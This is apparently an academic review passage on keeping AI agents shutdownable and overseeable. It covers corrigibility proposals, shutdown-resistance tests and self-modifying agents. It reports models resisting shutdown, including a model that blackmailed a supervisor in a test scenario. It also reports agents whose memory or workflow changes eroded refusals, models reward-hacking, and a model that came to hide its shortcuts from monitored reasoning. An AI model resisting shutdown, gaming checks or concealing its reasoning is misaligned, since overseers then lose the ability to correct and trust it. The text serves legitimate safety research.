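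In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes keeping agents from resisting shutdown by training them to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Such an agent might prefer making ten bottles to making nine in a one-hour run. But it would have no preference between a one-hour run and a two-hour run, however many bottles it would make in each. Resisting shutdown takes effort and only makes the run longer, so the agent has no reason to resist.

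Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents to be neutral about trajectory length by reducing their reward when they repeatedly choose the same length. Some of the agents move around a small grid, collecting coins and sometimes pressing a button that delays shutdown. Cullen and colleagues measure neutrality by the entropy of the trajectory lengths, which is highest when the agent chooses every length equally often, and usefulness by comparing the agent's coins with the most it could have collected in a trajectory of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

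Thorstad argues that this kind of neutrality sacrifices a lot of reward. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run, or 100 if it delays shutdown. An ordinary agent delays shutdown and collects 100, while a perfectly neutral one chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5. The neutral agent still gets the maximum usefulness score because it collects every coin it can in the time it has. Thorstad compares this agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes.

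The loss matters when a system should keep itself going, for example by refuelling in time to finish a furnace repair. But an overseer who wants to decide for herself how long the system runs may accept much of the loss. If the bottle company sees that a longer run would be worth 100 coins, it can extend the run.

### Ranked goals

Nayebi gives the agent five separate goals in a fixed order of importance. It should defer to people, preserve their access to the off switch, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and only then do its ordinary task. The task reward has a maximum, and the goals' weights are far enough apart that no amount of success at the task can outweigh a failure to defer.

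Nayebi proves that the best policy for such an agent in a single round of the off-switch game is always to announce its plan truthfully and wait for approval. This result doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty, so learning can't weaken the agent's deference as it does in the original game. But the agent has to ask before every action, and the bottle factory's overseer can review only one in every 5,000 actions its agents take.

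Nayebi also proves a theorem for several rounds that allows for small errors in how the agent learns its goals and makes its plans, but its conditions are very restrictive. The theorem requires three safety margins to exceed 2*Wγ*/(1 − *γ*). Here *γ* (gamma) is the value the agent puts on a reward one step away, as a fraction of the value of the same reward now, and *W* is the sum of the goals' weights, with the task counted at its maximum. One of the margins is at most *α*₄, the weight of the fourth goal, and *W* is more than 4*α*₄ because each of the first three goals weighs more than the fourth. So *γ*/(1 − *γ*) must be below 1/8, and *γ* below 1/9.

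The theorem therefore covers only agents that care very little about the next step, so patience is the obstacle, as in Thornley's third theorem. Its upper limit on the chance of failure also grows more than ninefold with each extra step, so a limit of one in a billion for one step becomes at best about 44% for ten steps.

Hackers might also overwrite the agent's goals. Nayebi proves, by an argument like the one behind Rice's theorem, that no method can determine for every altered agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The question is decidable if it covers only the next *H* steps, and Nayebi describes a fast randomised check for this that could keep the agent's code and users' data private. Passing the check doesn't rule out violations after those *H* steps, and random checks can miss rare violations, such as one that an agent commits only if a hundred coin tosses all land heads.

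*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining several of these ideas. It studies a game in which a machine can defer to a person, block its own shutdown or shut itself down. Incomplete preferences resemble those Thornley wants, and non-Archimedean utilities allow rankings like Nayebi's, in which no amount of a lesser good can outweigh a greater one.

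### Whether corrigibility survives learning

A corrigible learner has to stay corrigible as it changes, so its corrigible versions must form an invariant set, meaning that updating one always produces another. Even if each update has a 99.9% chance of preserving corrigibility, the chance of preserving it through 1,000 updates is about 37%.

An agent that judges changes to itself by its present goals tends to keep those goals. This helps the overseer if deference is one of them, but otherwise it makes the agent harder to correct. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong goal may pursue its programmers' intended goal only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction.

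Training may also leave the agent's goals undetermined in situations it has never encountered. Krakovna and Kramar, whose argument Thorstad examines, assume that every goal consistent with good behaviour in training is equally likely. They take any such goal that favours shutdown in a new situation and swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for some state that the agent can keep returning to. This produces another goal, which favours staying active. If there are many states the agent can keep returning to, most of the possible goals favour staying active.

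Thorstad replies that learners apply what they have already learned to new situations. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't have to learn separately not to steal an albino snake. This is a good objection to the assumption that all the goals are equally likely, and it suggests that training with many varied shutdown requests would help. It is less reassuring for an open-ended learner, which may keep reaching situations ever further from its training.

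Who the learner treats as its overseer can also change. Changing a sensor changed what Ashby's ultrastable system held steady. Similarly, whoever controls the channel through which a learner receives its targets controls its goals. If the bottle factory's program takes orders from the manager's account, it will take them from a thief who has her password but not from her successor, who has a new account.

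A learning program that could revise its idea of who oversees it would cope better with a new manager. But it might also conclude that its real overseer is the owner, or the manager as she would be if she were better informed, and ignore what she tells it. The company could prevent this by having the program accept stop commands only from a physical key, with a lock that the program can't alter. Only the person holding the key could then stop the program, but the program could still influence that person.

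### Corrigibility as the only goal

Some researchers would make corrigibility a system's only goal, so that it does ordinary work solely because its overseer wants the work done. The case for this runs as follows:

1. Any independent goal, such as making bottles, gives the system some reason to avoid corrections that interfere with it.
2. A system with no independent goal has no such reason.
3. Designers will probably get any goal slightly wrong. A system that is nearly corrigible will help them to find and fix the error, whereas one with a slightly wrong plan for the factory will defend it.

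The last step is the most attractive because it would let designers start with an imperfect system. If one update in 1,000 damages the system's corrigibility, but the system still helps its overseer repair the damage nine times out of ten, then lasting damage occurs once in 10,000 updates on average. The system would have a 37% chance of avoiding lasting damage for 10,000 updates, whereas without repair it would have about the same chance of avoiding it for only 1,000. Repair at this rate would delay the loss of corrigibility about tenfold, but would not prevent it.

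How well people can repair a system depends on the kind of error it has. A system that is wrong about who its overseer is will help the wrong person, and one that reports its own faults inaccurately will hide the evidence people need to fix them. Overseers are also least likely to notice these two kinds of error.

Pursuing corrigibility without limit could itself be harmful. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. A system that valued being corrected might make mistakes on purpose, like the agent whose shutdown reward is too high. Its designers would have to specify that it should accept correction without seeking it, which is the problem they started with.

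A system whose only goal is to accept its overseer's control is also open to a moral objection, because it would help a dishonest overseer as readily as an honest one. Thorstad's preferred kind of agent, which accepts shutdown because it respects what people want, might refuse to help a dishonest overseer, but it might also refuse an honest one it had misjudged. Which risk is worse depends on whether designers are more likely to fail at choosing the overseer or at giving the system good values, and nobody knows how to measure either likelihood.

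### Tests of whether models accept shutdown

In the most thorough study that Thorstad discusses of how language models respond to shutdown, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, each model was told that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, found a way to go on to later problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

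In cybernetic terms, the models treated the shutdown as a disturbance to their task. They had instructions to finish the problems, so many of these cases may reflect ambiguous instructions. With an added instruction to accept shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

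A team at Google DeepMind found that more specific instructions could eliminate the remaining resistance to shutdown in three leading models. Explaining how to shut down, which only meant continuing to use the command, was enough. Resistance also disappeared when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to explain if the models were trying to preserve themselves.

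In another test, which Anthropic reported in 2025, Claude 4 read fictional emails indicating that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The scenario was artificial, but a misunderstanding about how to shut down doesn't explain the blackmail.

Thorstad stresses that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task in which continuing would do no serious harm, and that most of the resistance left after clear instructions came from one model. These are good reasons not to infer that future systems will resist shutdown in an emergency. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026. Still, it is worrying for an overseer that the wording of a request could move the rate of resistance from over 90% to almost nothing. Even a 2% rate would leave about 20 of the bottle factory's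 1,000 agents running after an order to stop.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work. Researchers can use this method to turn any recorded task into a shutdown test, so they can test a wider range of situations without inventing new scenarios.

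## What current AI systems show about learning within bounds

A shutdown test examines a model as it is on the day of the test. Many systems that companies now run keep changing afterwards, though their weights usually stay the same.

### How deployed systems adapt

At the end of 2026, developers mostly keep a language model's weights fixed between releases, and adaptation during that time happens around the model. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists four ways researchers let agents develop. An agent can retrain its model on data it has produced, which changes the weights. Without changing them, it can also store experience in memory, create and improve tools, or reorganise the steps of its work. The bottle factory's program might retrain on its own past schedules, keep a note that one furnace heats slowly, write a small tool to forecast orders,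 or have three copies of itself propose schedules and pick the best.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, put all four into one formula. They write *θ* for the agent's model, memory, tools and workflow together. After each task, an update rule *f* produces a new version,

*θ*′ = *f*(*θ*, *τ*, *r*),

where *τ* is the record of what the agent did and *r* is the feedback it received. As with corrigibility, safety is sure to last only if the safe versions form an invariant set. Designers normally choose *f* to improve performance, which gives no reason to expect this.

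### What a test of a frozen version covers

Suppose the bottle company's engineers give the program 1,000 dangerous requests while its memory is empty, and it refuses them all. If the requests are typical, the engineers can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than about 0.3% of similar ones. A month later the program has 1,000 notes and consults 20 of them before each decision. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 notes from 1,000, and the engineers have tested none of them. The weights haven't changed, but the 0.3% limit applies only to the program with an empty memory.

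New tools also weaken the test. In an example from Shao and colleagues, an agent wrote a tool to find personal details such as names and phone numbers in customer data. The agent later used it on medical data, where the tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. An inspector who approved the tool for its original purpose would have missed the problem.

Fixed weights let an overseer return to the version that passed testing by deleting the agent's memory and tools, but this doesn't undo anything the agent did in the meantime. Testing also doesn't reveal everything about a model, even one that never changes. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, but that nobody knew this when it came out because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet.

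### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. When they then asked it a few open questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example saying that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers. In a control experiment, training on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class did not have the same effect, so the insecure code alone does not explain the misalignment. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant harming its users without telling them.

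Researchers at Anthropic later found a similar effect in a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its scores on all six of their misalignment tests began to worsen at about the time it started cheating in more than 2% of attempts. The scores did not worsen in a comparison run on the same tasks with a penalty that discouraged cheating.

A developer who checks only the skill the training was meant to change could miss such effects. But both experiments began with bad conduct, either insecure code or cheating, and most learning does not. They do not show what happens when an agent simply tries to get better at its work.

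### Agents that change themselves

Shao and colleagues tested this for all four kinds of change. In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked through a standard set of software problems three times and summarised the strategies it had used. The researchers then gave it harmful coding requests along with its summaries. In the workflow experiment, an optimiser spent 20 rounds improving the steps another agent used to solve coding problems. The weights stayed fixed in both experiments.

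| What changed | Harmful requests | Before | After | After an attempted fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The researchers tried to fix the problems with extra instructions. They told the first agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, and told the second to consider safety when combining answers. Both instructions helped, but neither fully restored the agent's original behavior.

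The new workflow, which looked harmless, made three attempts at each problem and then chose one, tending to pick more detailed answers. For a harmful request, the more detailed answer was often the more dangerous one. Simple arithmetic may explain most of the drop in refusals. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the workflow chooses a refusal only when all three attempts refuse, the agent refuses 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of the time, which is close to the observed 5.6%. Three attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the match may be partly luck, but the example shows how a sensible way of improving results can unintentionally remove a safeguard.

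Retraining also weakened safety. All the models that had trained on data they generated themselves scored worse on safety tests afterwards, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. Two of them were tested every ten steps over 200 steps of training, and their scores declined gradually. An agent trained to use a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites it had previously avoided. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

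Memory could change behaviour much more abruptly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent's behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds. Then the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and came to associate refunds with high ratings. By round 60 its safety score had collapsed. An overseer who tested it at round 50 would have had no warning. Ashby's regulators can use small errors to prevent large ones, but here the high rating made the first error look like a success.

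*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how this can happen without an attacker. An agent saves the interactions that received good feedback and later retrieves those most similar to its current task. If the feedback rewarded the wrong behavior, the agent will keep retrieving examples of that behavior to follow.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 agent histories by hand and gave them to seven leading models. In one, a medical agent had done well by reassuring patients and suggesting deep breathing. It then gave the same advice to someone who had been shot. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the unsafe precedent in more than 60% of cases, but none acted unsafely without the histories. Because the researchers chose the histories, the result shows that models are vulnerable to misleading experience, but it doesn't measure how often they would encounter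 it.

The evidence on tools is less clear. Eight models each worked through 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, they could write a tool for the first task and reuse it for a riskier second one. They behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The main results don't include agents that wrote a new tool each time, so it is hard to tell how much of the unsafe behavior came from reuse. In another test, the researchers hid malicious code in software projects and asked models to turn the projects into tools. The best model refused only 7.28% of the time, or 69% when told to check for safety first. This weakness is serious, but an agent that doesn't learn would have it too.

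None of this proves that agents which change themselves must become unsafe, because the update rules had no safety condition. An overseer could add one by testing every proposed change and accepting it only if the agent still refused harmful requests. To be 95% confident that an agent complies with fewer than 1% of such requests, the overseer needs about 299 tests without a failure. If the factory's 1,000 agents each changed their memory once a day, the overseer would need to run about 299,000 tests a day. Computers could run that many, but only for harms that a program can recognise. Even then, up to one in twenty of the agents that didn't meet the 1% standard would pass the tests by luck.

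### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of getting a high score without properly doing the task. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

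According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng also quotes on this point, features of the solutions that suggested cheating rose by 26% over the same run. If these features track the number of shortcuts exactly, a model that took 100 shortcuts at the start would have been taking 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 11 to about 46, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Much of the 61% would then have come from the model saying less about each shortcut. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have thought the penalty was working while the problem got worse.

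In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the model's thoughts, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the model had stopped mentioning them because the grader could see its thoughts. But the run was small, and Google did not use it to produce any released model.

The result resembles what happened when Ashby reversed one of the homeostat's connections and its switches reversed another. In both cases, someone intervened on one part of a system and another part changed to compensate. If the penalty depends on what the model writes, the model can reduce it by writing less, just as Mowrer's rat could stop the shocks by jumping onto the pedal.

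The training run differed from a homeostat in three ways. A homeostat picks new settings at random and keeps one that works, whereas training adjusts a model's weights a little at a time in a direction estimated to raise the reward. The homeostat also stops once its magnets are within limits. The training run had no such limit, and at the end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Finally, the homeostat's switches are part of the machine, but the model was changed by a separate training procedure. The adapting system was the model and that procedure together, so the figures don't show that the model intended to hide anything.

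The case also shows that a penalty's effect depends on what it acts on. In Anthropic's comparison run, a penalty on cheating prevented the wider harm. Google's penalty made the evidence that an overseer would use to detect cheating less reliable. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, so the problem extends beyond one company's training run.

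### The pace of development and the pace of oversight

Overseers also have to keep up with new versions. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

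Google reported that AI was automating some parts of its AI research but that the research had not accelerated significantly from end to end. The two findings concern different companies, so both could be right.

If METR is right, a safety review that takes as long as it used to will be more out of date when it ends. If progress is twice as fast, for example, the newest models will move as far beyond the model under review during a three-month review as they once did in six months. An equally skilled overseer would then face a wider capability gap, which Engels and colleagues found makes oversight less likely to succeed.

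One response is to slow development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

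That figure is discouraging for anyone who hoped the delay would hold back the technology. But the stated purpose was to give Anthropic's security and alignment staff six extra weeks before training starts, and the figure doesn't measure what they can do in that time. The delay will have been worthwhile if they finish work that would otherwise have come too late, but six weeks will make little difference if the work takes a year.

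### Proposals to run agents on cybernetic principles

In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) derive six principles for designing AI agents from the classical cybernetics of Ashby and Wiener, and call the result Agent Cybernetics. This position paper reports no experiments, but several of its recommendations are sensible and easy to try, such as reminding an agent of its original goal every 20 to 50 steps and checking its record of actions for signs that it is stuck in a loop.

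Its rule for agents that type commands into a computer is stricter. The agent may run commands that only read information. If it is confident enough, it may also run commands whose effects it can reverse. For destructive commands, such as deleting a database, it needs both that confidence and a person's approval. The rule works like a safety filter, and it depends on sorting the commands correctly, since a script that looks like routine maintenance might delete the database.

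In Ashby's ultrastable machine, the slow loop changes how the system behaves but not the limits on its essential variables. In the paper's version, by Wang and colleagues, the slow loop changes those limits if the agent keeps breaking them. A furnace controller built this way could respond to repeated overheating by raising its maximum safe temperature.

Wang and colleagues recognize the danger that goals will drift. They suggest that the agent could refer a decision about changing its goal to a person, and for research agents they require evidence and explicit confirmation before the goal changes. If a person controls every change, the limits stay outside the agent's control. But their design also lets agents reformulate their goals in other ways, and they list how to prevent runaway drift as an open problem. So their claim that the two loops resolve the conflict between stability and adaptability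 is unproven, and the design might give up the bound that an overseer wants to keep.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, address companies that run many agents. They apply control theory to the single agent, the theory of complex adaptive systems to groups of agents, cybernetics to the people supervising them, and reliability engineering to the whole fleet. They also claim that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially", because agents' variety grows while people's stays fixed.

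Their first formula for this is

*H*(O) ≥ *H*(A) − *H*(A | O),

where *H*(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour and *H*(O) that of the oversight system. The right-hand side is the mutual information between the two, which can never exceed *H*(O). The condition therefore holds for any overseer, including one who ignores the agents and tosses a coin, and it can't distinguish good oversight from bad.

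The paper also requires that people's variety, multiplied by the gain from tools such as automatic sorting of alerts, be at least as great as the agents' variety. Telukunta and colleagues would forbid deployment whenever it isn't. But this rule relies on the same weak premise as the argument from requisite variety, and it would forbid even the daily warehouse check, which works. The condition is also hard to apply because, as Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge, the entropy of agents' behaviour is difficult to estimate in practice.

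They support the framework with three studies of public records:

| What they examined | Main finding |
|---|---|
| 62 failures of AI agents | 82% involved more than one of the four layers |
| 22 tools for managing agents | None fully covered interactions between agents |
| 35 company deployments | All fell in the lowest band of maturity |

Language models sorted the failures into layers, and the first author settled disagreements. One model's classifications agreed well across two differently worded prompts (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but agreed less with those of a model from another company (0.64). The 82% shows that the four layers can describe most failures, but nobody has tested whether a company using the framework would have fewer of them.

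The result for the 35 deployments follows largely from how the score is calculated. The score is 0.6 times the weakest layer's score plus 0.4 times the average of all four layers, and the lowest band ends at 0.25. Every company scored zero for managing interactions between agents, so each would have needed an average of at least 0.83 on the other three layers to leave the lowest band. The researchers also counted a safeguard as absent if a company had not described it publicly. They report that they had wrongly expected more failures to begin in groups of agents or in human supervision, and had wrongly expected supervision to be the companies' weakest layer.

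The framework's more useful ideas, including one about how failures spread, don't depend on these studies. If each failure causes *k* others on average, and *k* is below 1, a single failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − *k*) failures in total, including itself. That is 2 if *k* is 0.5 and 10 if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the average total grows without limit as the fleet grows. Learning could raise *k* without anyone noticing, so Telukunta and colleagues also suggest dividing the fleet into isolated cells. If the bottle company split its 1,000 agents into cells of 20 that shared no memory, tools or messages, a failure could affect at most 20 agents, whatever they had learned. A flaw in the model they all run on could still affect every cell at once.

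Dividing the agents also limits how fast the overseer's task grows. With 100 agents, 4,950 pairs might affect each other, and with 200 agents, 19,900 pairs might. Telukunta and colleagues therefore argue that a company that makes it easier to deploy agents has to expand its oversight at the same time. They say this happened on platforms they have run, but give no figures.

They would also adjust agents' freedom according to how many errors they make. If the bottle company requires 99.9% of its agents' 2.4 million daily actions to be acceptable, it has an error budget of 2,400 a day, and it gives the agents less freedom as they use up that budget. This is regulation by error, so it can't prevent a disaster that isn't preceded by smaller errors. The company also has to detect errors to count them. If its agents learned to take shortcuts without mentioning them, as the model in Google's training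 run did, little of the budget could appear to be used, and the company might give them more freedom.
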